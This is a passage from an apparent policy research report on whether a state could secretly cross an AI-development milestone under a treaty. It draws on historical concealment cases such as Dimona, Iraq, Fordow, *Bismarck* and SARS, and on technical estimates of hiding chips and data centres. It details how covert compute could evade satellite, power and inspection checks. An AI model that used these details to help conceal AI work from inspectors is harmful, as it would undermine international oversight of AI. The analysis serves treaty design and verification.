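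Data from Miller (2021) can be used to separate missed programmes from false accusations. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, coded close to 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether a country was seeking nuclear weapons or would seek them, usually within ten years. He counted an assessment as correct if it gave better than even odds to something that happened, or worse than even odds to something that didn't. Nearly 80 per cent were correct. The table reworks figures from the online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation*.

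| Period | Assessments of states that sought weapons | Share that missed this | Assessments of states that did not | Share that wrongly predicted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 18 | 22% | 25 | 72% |
| 1960–66 | 56 | 23% | 100 | 8% |

American analysts almost stopped making false accusations, but they kept missing the same share of real cases. Miller credits the improvement to learning from early failures. Fewer false accusations would have made each accusation far more reliable. If one state in ten was really seeking weapons, an accusation would have been right 11 per cent of the time with the 1957–58 record and 52 per cent with the later one.

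These were judgements about intentions, often years ahead, and some countries appear many times. The 23 per cent therefore does not measure the chance that a secret plant will stay secret.

### The programmes that nobody has found

These error rates leave out programmes that are still secret. If an agency missed one, its report of no programme would count as correct, so underestimates are probably even more common than Bollfrass found. Some apparent overestimates might also prove correct if more records became public.

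The same problem affects the most complete list of nuclear plants. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, looked for every plant built between 1939 and 2012 that could make material for a bomb, either by enriching uranium or by extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. They found 241 in 31 countries, and a version of the data released by Fuhrmann (2016), in *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, has 253. They coded a plant as covert if, according to public records, work on it began without the outside world knowing. Of the 31 countries, 21 built at least one covert plant.

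Secrecy was thus normal, but the data cannot show how often it worked. Fuhrmann and Tkach included a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed that it existed, so every covert plant on their list has been exposed. The discovery rate would be 100 per cent if those 21 countries were the only ones that ever hid a plant, but 75 per cent if seven more did so and were never caught. Fuhrmann and Tkach expect any missing plants to be mostly recent, since those have had less time to be discovered.

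South Africa shows that a successful programme could easily have stayed off such lists. It built six nuclear weapons during the 1980s, began dismantling them in July 1990 and announced this only in March 1993. RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016) notes that American officials knew South Africa wanted them and might be able to build them, but not that it had succeeded. American officials were similarly wrong about Iraq before 1991 and India before its 1998 test. In each case the deception lasted for years and involved thousands of people, so a large workforce does not guarantee a leak.

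Argentina also revealed its own secret uranium enrichment plant. It began building the plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1978, and its president announced it in November 1983. Only about a dozen people had known of the whole project. Bollfrass quotes a former Argentine official who said that an American embassy attaché had asked to inspect the site because of satellite images, and that the Argentines camouflaged everything and gave him a false tour. The CIA said in 1985 that it had known about the plant since 1981, but the earlier assessments that Bollfrass found do not mention it.

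### Why some programmes are easier to find

Miller (2017) argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that civilian nuclear power programmes make a hidden weapons programme more likely to be exposed, even though they provide trained staff and much of the equipment for one, which seems to make hiding it easier. Spies can gather information through the foreign companies that supply a civilian programme, and can watch its reactors and scientists. Civilian programmes also usually bring inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

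Miller counts 17 countries that pursued nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009. Seven had no nuclear energy programme at the time, and only five had started one before they sought weapons. Another 28 countries had energy programmes and never pursued weapons. These numbers suggest that civilian programmes rarely lead to weapons programmes, but they do not measure how much more often a weapons programme is detected when the country also has a civilian one.

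Bollfrass's findings only partly support Miller's argument. Stricter IAEA inspections coincided with more accurate intelligence, even where inspectors only checked the records of declared sites. But intelligence agencies were more often wrong about large programmes and those that produced nuclear energy, probably because civilian programmes are easy to notice but hard to interpret. If so, this would be a problem for an AI agreement, since the leading AI laboratories are just as easy to notice.

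A state that wants to avoid attention may do better with no civilian programme. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp finding that most countries that independently developed gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, did so undetected. The political scientist Vipin Narang calls this strategy hiding. He distinguishes it from sprinting openly for a bomb, hedging by building up the ability to make one without deciding to do so, and sheltering behind a powerful ally. A hider hopes to reveal a finished weapon when it is too late for anyone to stop it. Miller adds that a state may hide even if it expects to be discovered eventually, because the delay leaves its enemies less time to act.

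The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) explains why centrifuges suit a hidden programme. Enriching enough uranium for about ten bombs a year would take some 10,000 centrifuges. They would fit in 10,000 square metres and use about 300 kilowatts, like a large commercial building. A reactor making enough plutonium for ten bombs would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, which satellites could detect. The council thought the surest way to find hidden stocks of weapons was through people who knew about them.

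A declared enrichment plant is a closer comparison for an AI laboratory in a known data centre. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, quotes an analysis by Marvin Miller of inspections at such a plant. Inspectors could tell from particles on its surfaces whether it had made weapons-grade uranium, but they could not verify how much it was able to produce. Its operator could therefore understate its capacity and make extra low-enriched uranium after they left. Inspectors at an AI laboratory might similarly confirm which model was running without learning how much of the research it did.

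### Six cases compared

The table covers four nuclear programmes in countries that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, one in Israel, which never joined, and a Russian missile that broke a different treaty. "First suspicion" means the earliest suspicion that is now public.

| Case | Secret work began | First suspicion | Proof | Source of discovery | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's reactor at Dimona | 1955, with construction by 1958 | 1960 | December 1960 | American intelligence, then Israel's admission | Questions and visits, no sanctions |
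| Iraq before 1991 | 1981 | 1980s, but only of a small effort | 1991 | A defector and inspectors after a lost war | The UN ordered the programme's destruction |
| Iran's enrichment and its Natanz plant | 1985, with construction at Natanz from about 2000 | By 2002 | February 2003 | An exiled opposition group, then inspectors | Talks, then UN sanctions from 2006 |
| Iran's Fordow plant | About 2006 | Before 2009 | September 2009 | Western intelligence, then Iran's own letter | More UN sanctions in 2010 |
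| North Korea's enrichment | Late 1990s | By 2002 | November 2010 | Intelligence, then North Korea itself | The United States and its partners stopped fuel aid |
| Russia's banned cruise missile | Mid-2000s | About 2011 | American finding in 2014, which Russia denied | American intelligence | Protests, then American withdrawal in 2019 |

Israel hid Dimona from the United States, a friendly government. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* quotes the historians Avner Cohen and William Burr, who date the American discovery to the last months of 1960. Israel had secretly decided on the programme more than five years earlier and had been building for at least two. Cohen and Burr argue that a discovery one or two years sooner might have ended the project, because Washington could have pressed its suppliers, France and Norway. An official American review in January 1961 called for much more attention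 to such programmes and to countries' political motives. Even so, American agencies tended to underestimate Israel's progress for the rest of the decade. American scientists visited Dimona in the 1960s on terms that Israel controlled, and President Nixon later accepted Israel's silence about its weapons.

Iraq's nuclear weapons programme escaped notice partly because American analysts expected a different kind of programme. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. In 1983 the CIA could not identify a weapons programme, and judged that Iraq would need a large foreign reactor to get a bomb by the 1990s. On the second day of the 1991 Gulf War, American officials said that air strikes had crippled Iraq's small nuclear programme. Inspectors, who gained access because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the war, later found that the programme was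 much larger and less damaged than officials had said, and probably only a few years from producing a crude weapon. Country B could make a similar mistake about AI if it watched for enormous new training runs while Country A automated its research with models it already had.

Iran's case depended partly on when it had to report a new plant. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed the Natanz site, which American agencies had reportedly already spotted. Iran replied that it did not have to declare a plant until 180 days before nuclear material went in. This was a fair defence of building the plant without declaring it, but Iran had also tested centrifuges elsewhere with undeclared uranium.

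In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule, which required it to report a nuclear plant as soon as it decided to build one. In 2007 it said it was returning to the old rule, but the IAEA said Iran could not make that change alone. Iran relied on the old rule again in September 2009, when it declared the Fordow plant, inside a mountain near Qom, four days before the American, British and French leaders exposed it. An AI treaty that required a report within fourteen days of crossing a milestone could lead to the same kind of dispute about when the fourteen days began.

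Iran kept its enrichment work secret for about 17 years, until it was revealed in 2002, but kept its later enrichment plant at Fordow secret for only about three. A likely reason is that foreign agencies were by then watching Iran closely. A government already caught hiding one AI milestone would probably find it harder to hide the next.

In October 2002 an American envoy accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. Montgomery still thought the claim dubious in 2010. Pakistan appeared to have passed centrifuge technology to North Korea in the late 1990s, but some experts said that centrifuges alone did not prove a developed programme. In November 2010 North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. The Americans had been right that a programme existed, although it is still unclear how advanced it was in 2002.

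North Korea's plutonium programme shows that detecting a programme early may not be enough to stop it. The United States spotted the reactor in 1982, two years after construction began, and realised in 1984 that it was large enough for plutonium production. But the United States was not convinced that North Korea wanted weapons until 1989, and it organised international action only in 1992. By then, the IAEA thought that North Korea had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. War on the Rocks reports that the CIA saw a 50-50 chance that North Korea already had such weapons, an estimate that may have influenced officials who considered military action in 1994.

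### How long a secret lasted

The nuclear cases allow a better estimate of the yearly chance of discovery than the Soviet biological programme did. Dimona stayed secret for about 5 years, Iraq's programme for 10, Iran's enrichment for 17, Fordow for 3 and North Korea's enrichment for perhaps 5. That is five discoveries in 40 years of hiding, or about 12 per cent a year. South Africa's weapons and Argentina's plant add about 15 years of hiding, which ended when the governments disclosed them. Including them lowers the figure to about 9 per cent, close to the 7 per cent from the Soviet case.

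At those rates, the chance of discovery in the first six months would be only about 5 or 6 per cent, far below the 50 per cent needed to make A comply in the earlier comparison. The estimate is rough because it rests on a few famous cases, and any programmes that nobody has found would lower it. But most of these states hid whole sites that inspectors had no reason to visit, whereas an AI treaty could put inspectors in the known laboratories from the start.

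The IAEA aims to detect violations much faster at the sites it inspects. Cochran lists its goals as one month for material that could go straight into a weapon, three months for the same material inside used fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or time in a reactor. The agency bases these goals on estimates of how long a prepared state would need to make weapon parts. Yet it estimates that such a state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into finished parts in seven to ten days. Cochran objected that this left no time for diplomacy, or even for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to the Security Council. He also noted that inspections were less frequent than the goals required.

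An AI treaty could use the same method and base its inspection schedule on how soon a party could benefit from secretly reaching the milestone. The hypothetical treaty between A and B relied on a test every three months. If automated research could give A a decisive lead in six months, and A reached the milestone just after one test, B would have only three months to act after the next test, even if A reported the result honestly.

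### Why Russia hid its missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, and American officials said Russia was developing a banned cruise missile by the mid-2000s. They said Russia tested it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each test could look legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia denied this and said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres.

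The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014. NATO declared a violation only in December 2018, a decade after the first flight tests. Detection worked fairly well, but the United States spent years failing to change Russia's behaviour and found it hard to share its evidence without exposing its sources and methods.

Russia could have left the treaty lawfully with six months' notice. In the mid-2000s its officials complained to the Americans that countries such as China were free to build missiles that Russia could not, and raised the possibility of withdrawing. But leaving openly would have put the blame on Russia and freed the United States to build the same weapons. By hiding the missile, Russia got its weapon while the United States stayed bound by the treaty, which ended when the United States withdrew.

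### Why North Korea and Iran later broke limits openly

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, with one day's notice instead of the required three months. It argued that it had served the rest of the notice period in 1993, when it gave notice of withdrawal but suspended it just before the notice period ended. Before the 2003 announcement, it had expelled the inspectors and begun to restart its reactor. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Lawful withdrawal may therefore give other countries less warning than a treaty's text suggests.

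Exposure had made open refusal more attractive to North Korea. A 1994 deal had given it fuel oil and the promise of new reactors in return for freezing its plutonium programme. After the 2002 accusation, the fuel deliveries stopped and the deal collapsed, so it had less to lose by leaving the treaty. It could also threaten Seoul with artillery, which made attacking North Korea very risky. It openly restarted a reactor that satellites could see anyway, but for years it kept denying that it had an enrichment programme.

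Iran openly exceeded the limits in its 2015 nuclear deal to put pressure on the other parties, which could work only if they knew what it was doing. The deal, made with six powers, limited its uranium to 3.67 per cent enrichment and its stock to 300 kilograms in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. A year later Iran announced that it would exceed the limits in steps, which it said it could reverse if it got the promised benefits. It passed both limits in July 2019, resumed enrichment at Fordow that November and reached 60 per cent enrichment in April 2021, compared with about 90 per cent for weapons-grade uranium. The pressure did not bring lasting relief from sanctions, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz and Fordow.

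In these cases, governments hid what they could plausibly keep secret while they still valued the agreement or the goodwill it brought. They refused openly when others could already see the activity, when the benefits had ended, or when they wanted to bargain. These conditions broadly match the earlier formula, except that the formula leaves out open breaches meant to win concessions. If B broke its own promises under an AI treaty, A might announce a crossing and refuse inspectors to force B to keep them.

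Iraq's response to the bombing of Osirak also supports the model's conclusion that a harsher response can lead violators to hide what they are doing. Osirak was a known reactor that the IAEA inspected, and Iraq learned from its destruction to avoid building anything so visible. The closest equivalent in AI would be a rival attacking or embargoing the first laboratory to report the milestone, which would give the next laboratory to reach it a strong reason to say nothing.

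## Governments that misreported warship sizes, disease outbreaks and economic figures

Many international rules take effect only when a government reports a fact about itself, and an AI trigger would work the same way. Governments have had to report the size of their battleships, outbreaks of disease and the state of their economies, and some have reported them late or falsely. These cases resemble a hidden AI milestone more than secret weapons programmes do, because the activity was often legal and the consequences followed from the report.

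### Battleships that were larger than anyone admitted

Between the world wars, the main naval powers agreed to limit the size of their battleships. Coe and Vaynman argue that these limits needed no inspectors, because spies and newspapers could keep track of ships that took years to build, usually in the open. In 1932 the British Admiralty thought there could be no real doubt about how many ships a country had or how big their guns were. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty believed a "large excess would be readily detected".

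Two famous battleships tested the limit of 35,000 tons of standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea but without its fuel.

| Ship | What other governments were told or believed | True standard displacement | Excess over 35,000 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bismarck* (Germany) | 35,000 tons, according to Germany | About 41,000 tons | 17% |
| *Yamato* (Japan) | No figure from Japan; foreign estimates of 43,000 to 46,000 tons | About 64,000 tons | 83% |

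Germany accepted the limit in a 1937 agreement with Britain and said that *Bismarck* complied. The Admiralty still believed this when the war began. Other countries raised their limit to 45,000 tons in 1938, but Germany did not correct its figure, perhaps because that would have exposed the earlier lie.

Japan had left the naval treaties at the end of 1936, so *Yamato* broke no agreement, but other countries wanted to know its size. Japanese diplomats hinted at 40,000 tons, while the Americans and British believed the new ships would be at least 43,000, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. Time reported in 1938 that the treaty powers had heard of 46,000-ton ships, which was still about 18,000 tons too low. For most of the war, Allied navies also thought *Yamato* had 16-inch guns, but they were 18.1-inch.

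Coe and Vaynman's claim therefore holds for the number of battleships but not for their size. In their defence, a battleship 17 per cent over the weight limit barely changes the balance of power, and foreign governments did suspect that Japan's new ships were too heavy. But an AI milestone is more like a ship's tonnage than the number of ships, because it concerns what happens inside known laboratories.

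### How Japan's silence set off a treaty clause in 1938

Britain, France and the United States signed a new naval treaty in London in 1936. The text, which Papers Past reproduces, kept the limit of 35,000 tons. Japan had refused to join, so Article 25, known as the escalator clause, let the parties exceed the treaty's limits if a country outside it authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke them. A party could exceed them only as far as its national security required, and had to consult the others.

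In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building ships over the limit. Japan refused to say. In its reply of 12 February, quoted in a chronology on ibiblio, Japan argued that sharing information would do nothing for fair disarmament unless the size of each country's fleet was also limited.

The three governments then had to decide whether Japan's refusal to answer was enough to justify using Article 25. In a telegram, the US State Department admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship and called the use of Article 25 "open to serious objection", but said that Japan's refusal to provide information definitely affected American security. France was more reluctant. According to State Department records, a French diplomat said that his government could not establish with certainty that Japan was building such ships, and warned that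 larger battleships would have grave consequences for France. *NAVY STRENGTH*, an April press report on Papers Past, says that France would stay within the limit unless another European power exceeded it.

Britain and the United States went ahead anyway, and on 30 June the three countries signed a protocol raising the limit to 45,000 tons, the First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that day (Hansard, 1938). The Americans had at first wanted no upper limit. A few days later, a British minister told the Commons that new talks with Japan would achieve nothing because Japan had been unwilling to give any information or assurances (Hansard, 1938).

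The parties were right about Japan, which had begun building *Yamato* in November 1937. The clause worked without proof because the parties treated Japan's silence as a reason to act. But they had to stretch its wording, which referred to an actual ship and not to a refusal to answer questions. An AI treaty would avoid that problem if, as suggested earlier, its obligations took effect unless each state showed that it was below the milestone.

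The response was also easy to carry out, because each country could build bigger ships. A triggered AI agreement places no limits on B before the trigger fires, so B could not punish A's silence in this way.

### Why countries delay reporting disease outbreaks

A government that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourism within days. In *Going Viral*, Cevik (2020) examined travel between 38,184 pairs of countries from 1995 to 2017 and found that infectious disease reduced tourism substantially. Other countries may also close their borders, even when the World Health Organization (WHO) advises against it.

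States have had a duty to report some diseases since the 1950s. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* describes the older rules, which required states to notify the WHO of cholera, plague or yellow fever within 24 hours. The WHO could not enforce these rules, and some countries did not comply because they feared that others would overreact. The WHO also could not publish what it learned from other sources without the affected country's consent.

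The weakness of these rules became obvious with SARS, a new respiratory disease that appeared in southern China in November 2002. According to Ge (2025) in *Empowered by Information*, a system that scans online news alerted the WHO on 27 November. The WHO asked China for information, but the government dismissed the request. The WHO asked again on 10 February 2003, after reports in the Hong Kong media, and China confirmed the outbreak but said it was under control. The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March, about three and a half months after the system first alerted it. SARS reached 29 countries, infected more than 8,000 people and cost the world economy an estimated $30 billion to $100 billion, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*.

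These events do not prove that China delayed because it feared economic losses, since local officials may also have been confused or afraid of their superiors. Meningitis in Africa provides better evidence, because the consequences of reporting it changed twice. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines reports to the WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. In 1988, after an outbreak during the Hajj, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated. The vaccine cost $55, more than many could afford, and Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries known to have the disease. From 1996, countries that showed they had an epidemic could get subsidised vaccine through a new international scheme.

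Compared with the earlier trend, an additional 5.0 per cent of countries stopped reporting cases each year under the Saudi rules. Once countries could get vaccine by reporting cases, an additional 6.2 per cent started each year. Reporting of measles, which carried no penalty or reward, showed no similar change. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles as a comparison, the estimated fall in reporting shrank to 3.4 per cent a year and became less certain, while the rise remained clear at 6.6 per cent.

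Reports fell much more in countries with little history of meningitis. Laxminarayan and colleagues explain that a country with frequent epidemics would not have been believed if it had suddenly reported none. Better vaccination is unlikely to explain the fall, because it should also have reduced reports from the worst-affected countries. The WHO standardised its reporting methods when the vaccine scheme began, which may account for part of the later rise. Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that their study was observational and cannot prove cause and effect.

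If AI follows the same pattern, the country that everyone expects to reach the milestone first will find it hardest to deny having reached it. A country that other governments believe is a year behind could hide its success more easily, because they already expect it to report that it hasn't reached the milestone.

### What happened when the WHO could publish without consent

Member states revised the rules in 2005 and now have to notify the WHO of any event that may be an international health emergency. The WHO can share information from unofficial sources if the country won't cooperate. Ge models why this might make governments more honest. A country that is close to the major powers expects help if it reports an outbreak, so it reports anyway. An isolated country expects border closures and little help, so it stays silent if it can. If the WHO is likely to publish the news regardless,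 silence no longer prevents the closures, and the isolated country may as well report.

Ge tested this on 2,874 outbreak notices that the WHO published between 1996 and 2020, using data for 151 countries. Ge measured a country's isolation by how differently it voted from the United States at the United Nations. After the reform, reporting rose more in isolated countries. For a country with one notice a year, each additional point of voting distance from the United States was associated with about 0.15 to 0.77 more notices a year, depending on the statistical controls. The effect was weaker when Ge fixed each country's isolation at its pre-reform level, and in one version of that analysis it could have been due to chance.

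More notices might mean only that the WHO was publishing more, or that isolated countries were having worse outbreaks. Ge found the same result after removing notices that showed no sign of government cooperation, and after controlling for outbreaks in a separate medical database. The effect of the new legal power is harder to separate from the shock of SARS, during which the WHO had already published information without China's approval. Ge dates the reform from 2005, two years before it took legal effect, arguing that governments had already changed their expectations.

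An AI treaty could give an international body the same power to publish. The United States and China trade heavily with each other, but this might not make either more willing to report a crossing. Ge found that political distance predicted travel bans during the COVID-19 pandemic better than economic or geographic distance did. Each country would probably expect a hostile response from the other, just as an isolated country expects one from the major powers.

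The power to publish also helps only if the body can find out what has happened. In Ge's model, the WHO always knows how serious an outbreak is. It can often learn this in real outbreaks because sick people visit hospitals and cross borders. Journalists help too. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* links the internet and a free press to faster reporting. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* finds an association between civil liberties and shorter delays, though its data cannot show that openness caused them. Even a well-informed body may hesitate to publish. Ge notes that the WHO works by consensus, and that countries it has embarrassed can obstruct its investigations or reduce its independence.

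### Greece's deficits

Countries that wanted to adopt the euro were supposed to keep their government deficits at or below 3 per cent of GDP. Greece joined in 2001 after reporting a deficit of less than 2 per cent for 1999. In 2004 a new Greek government and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, revised the figure to 3.4 per cent. Part of the gap came from a dispute about when to record spending on weapons, so Greece's original figure partly reflected a generous reading of the rules.

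In the spring of 2009 Greece forecast a budget deficit of 3.7 per cent of GDP for the year. After an election that October, the new government raised the forecast to 12.5 per cent, and the final figure was above 15 per cent. Lenders lost confidence, and Greece needed an international rescue in 2010.

Eurostat had repeatedly questioned Greek figures but could not audit the accounts behind them. The European Commission had asked for stronger powers in 2005, but member governments refused to grant them until 2010, probably because they did not want auditors examining their own books. B's government might likewise weaken the inspections it most wanted in A, because the same inspectors would visit its own laboratories.

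Both Greek revisions came soon after an opposition party took office and could blame its predecessor. A change of government might expose a hidden AI milestone in the same way, but only in a country with competitive elections, and probably too late to matter if automated research moves quickly.

Officials who correct false figures may also need protection. Andreas Georgiou took over the Greek statistical office in 2010 and produced figures that Eurostat accepted. Greek prosecutors pursued him for years, and in 2017 a court gave him a suspended sentence for sending figures to Eurostat without his board's approval. Staff who run an AI milestone test could face similar pressure from a government that disliked the score.

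Since 2011 the European Union has been able to fine a country up to 0.2 per cent of its GDP for misreporting its deficit or debt. It imposed the first such fine in 2015, charging Spain about €19 million over hidden health spending in Valencia. This is a real example of a separate penalty for deceit, called r in the earlier comparison of complying, refusing and hiding. But Spain belongs to a union with courts and a budget, and no similar body could make the United States or China pay.

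### Countries that may have understated their income

Some poor countries have a reason to look poorer than they are, unlike Greece, which wanted to look healthier. The World Bank's International Development Association (IDA) offers grants and cheap loans to countries whose income per head is below a limit. Countries normally leave the scheme after three consecutive years above the limit, according to LISER's *The double edged effects of IDA aid on conflict and governance* (2025). Other donors tend to cut their aid as well. *The Effect of Aid on Growth* (Galiani, Knack and colleagues, 2016) found that aid as a share of national income falls by about 59 per cent on average after a country crosses the limit.

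Income limits for aid are a close parallel to an AI milestone, because a government can avoid the consequences of crossing the limit by reporting a number slightly below it. Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017), in *Does it pay to be poor?*, looked for signs of this in the distribution of reported incomes around the limit. If governments reported honestly, the limit should not affect how many countries fall just below it. An unusual pattern there, found only in aid-dependent countries, would suggest that some of them had adjusted their figures.

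A suspicious pattern appeared among aid-dependent countries, and only those countries, in old printed editions of the *World Bank Atlas*, which show figures close to those that governments first reported. The pattern was absent from the World Bank's current database, which includes many later revisions.

The evidence is fairly weak because the result changes somewhat when particular countries are left out. Kerner, Jerven and Beatty called their findings "more suggestive than definitive" in an earlier version, *Are Development Statistics Manipulable?* (2014). If they are right, statisticians eventually corrected the false figures, but probably after donors had used them to allocate aid.

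### Why military competition makes honesty harder to buy

Vaccine was an effective reward because governments with an epidemic needed it and lost little by admitting that they had one. A state that reports an AI milestone may lose a lead over its main rival, so the reward would have to be much larger. In the base case of the earlier comparison, with a 0.30 chance of discovery, hiding was worth 42 to A and complying was worth 20. A reward given only for reporting would therefore have to be worth more than 22 to A, which is more than A gets from the whole agreement.

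The countries receiving the report would also have different interests in the AI case. Most governments want a foreign outbreak to end, if only to protect their own people, and the rest of the eurozone had reason to keep Greece solvent. A rival that learned A had reached the milestone might instead want A's research to fail. Even if the treaty imposed no penalty for reporting, A would have to worry about sabotage, theft or an attack.

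Outbreaks and deficits tend to get worse while a government hides them, and eventually patients turn up abroad or lenders demand repayment. A hidden AI lead could instead grow more valuable with time.

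## What technical studies say a hidden crossing would reveal

What outsiders could notice about a hidden crossing depends on where the work happens. If country A moved its automated research to an undeclared site, country B could search for the chips and the building. If A left the research in a known data centre, B would need evidence of how the laboratory works.

### How many chips a state could hide

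Estimates of hidden computing power usually start with chips, because only a few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too. That would leave about a million chips, or 5 per cent of the total, as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

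The limit may be too low if a government is hiding its own country's chips, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. The data centres Epoch AI has located hold only 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large data centres. If A's government asked a well-known company to move some chips to a secret site, those chips would still count as traced until somebody checked their location.

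The AI Futures Project estimated, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China begins a year before a deal and does the job well, and that American enforcement is competent. The project's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so a deal at that time would leave between 200,000 and 2.8 million hidden. *Introducing Plan A* gives a slightly higher figure of 1.5 per cent for the chips that the two governments would fail to track down. A researcher at MIRI guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under MIRI's proposed ban, but added that nobody knows. He expected the number to fall over time as chips broke down.

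Past smuggling shows how hard it is to count hidden chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, extrapolated from known cases to estimate how many AI chips smugglers brought into China in 2024. CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a median of 10 per cent. For inference, which means running a model after training, the range was 1 to 30 per cent and the median 6 per cent. Ranges this wide would be little use to an inspector who had to certify that no chips were missing.

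The United States would not need smugglers to hide these chips, since American companies buy them legally and could set some aside before the government declared the rest. The AI Futures Project's range applies only to China, so it is little help in estimating how many chips the United States could hide.

### Finding the building

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment that removes it is the main outward sign of a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how this sign becomes less noticeable as a site gets smaller.

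| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | Visibility from above, without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on such a small building | Satellites can usually find it |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Hard to tell from other buildings |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Nothing distinctive |

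The 10 MW figure comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to find data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single analysis of public images, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also expect deliberate concealment to make detection harder. They think nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

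Electricity records are of limited use for finding a hidden data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw heavy, steady power. A search for such loads would produce a long list of mostly innocent sites. A government could also avoid the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply that.

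*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite images, inspections of suspicious sites and supplier records, since a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips. It warns that even these methods would struggle against a well-guarded site in an unexpected place or training spread over many small clusters.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model in an underwater data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The centre would need 150 to 200 MW and perhaps 75 to 100 sealed pods spread over several hectares of seabed. The state could manage power and cooling but not repairs. Unexpected failures interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips 419 times in 54 days. At the same failure rate, a 100,000-chip cluster would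 be interrupted about every half hour, and many of the repairs involve someone unplugging a part or cleaning a cable.

B would have trouble finding such a site once it was running. Teague and colleagues calculate that its heat would usually disperse before measurably warming the surface. A listening device could pick up the hum of its transformers only from within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres, which generally means inside A's territorial waters, and many harmless installations make the same sound. B's best chance to find it would come during construction and maintenance, because only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables and B can track them. Teague and colleagues conclude that an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be much easier for a cheat to use.

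### What a hidden site could achieve

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The rest of the world has about 200 million, roughly half of which are used for AI research, so the covert project has about 1/200 of the declared research capacity. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the group calculated that a military AI project using the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

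That calculation is sensitive to how much progress depends on computing power. If progress were proportional to computing power, a project with a two-hundredth of the declared data centres' capacity would need 200 years to match one year of their work. If progress grew only with the square root of computing power, it would need about 14 years. Both rules are simplified illustrations, and the real relationship is uncertain. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that studies of automated research have reached different conclusions about how much a chip shortage would slow it.

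Some research needs very few chips. Scher cites a study of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and several of the most important ideas bring much larger gains at large scale. Researchers at a hidden site could therefore produce plenty of promising ideas without being able to tell which would work in large models.

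A might then try the ideas on its declared computers. Scher suggests that inspectors catch this by reviewing the code of large training runs for unfamiliar methods. The check makes sense under a ban on research, but under a triggered agreement new methods are legal until the trigger fires, so finding one wouldn't prove a violation.

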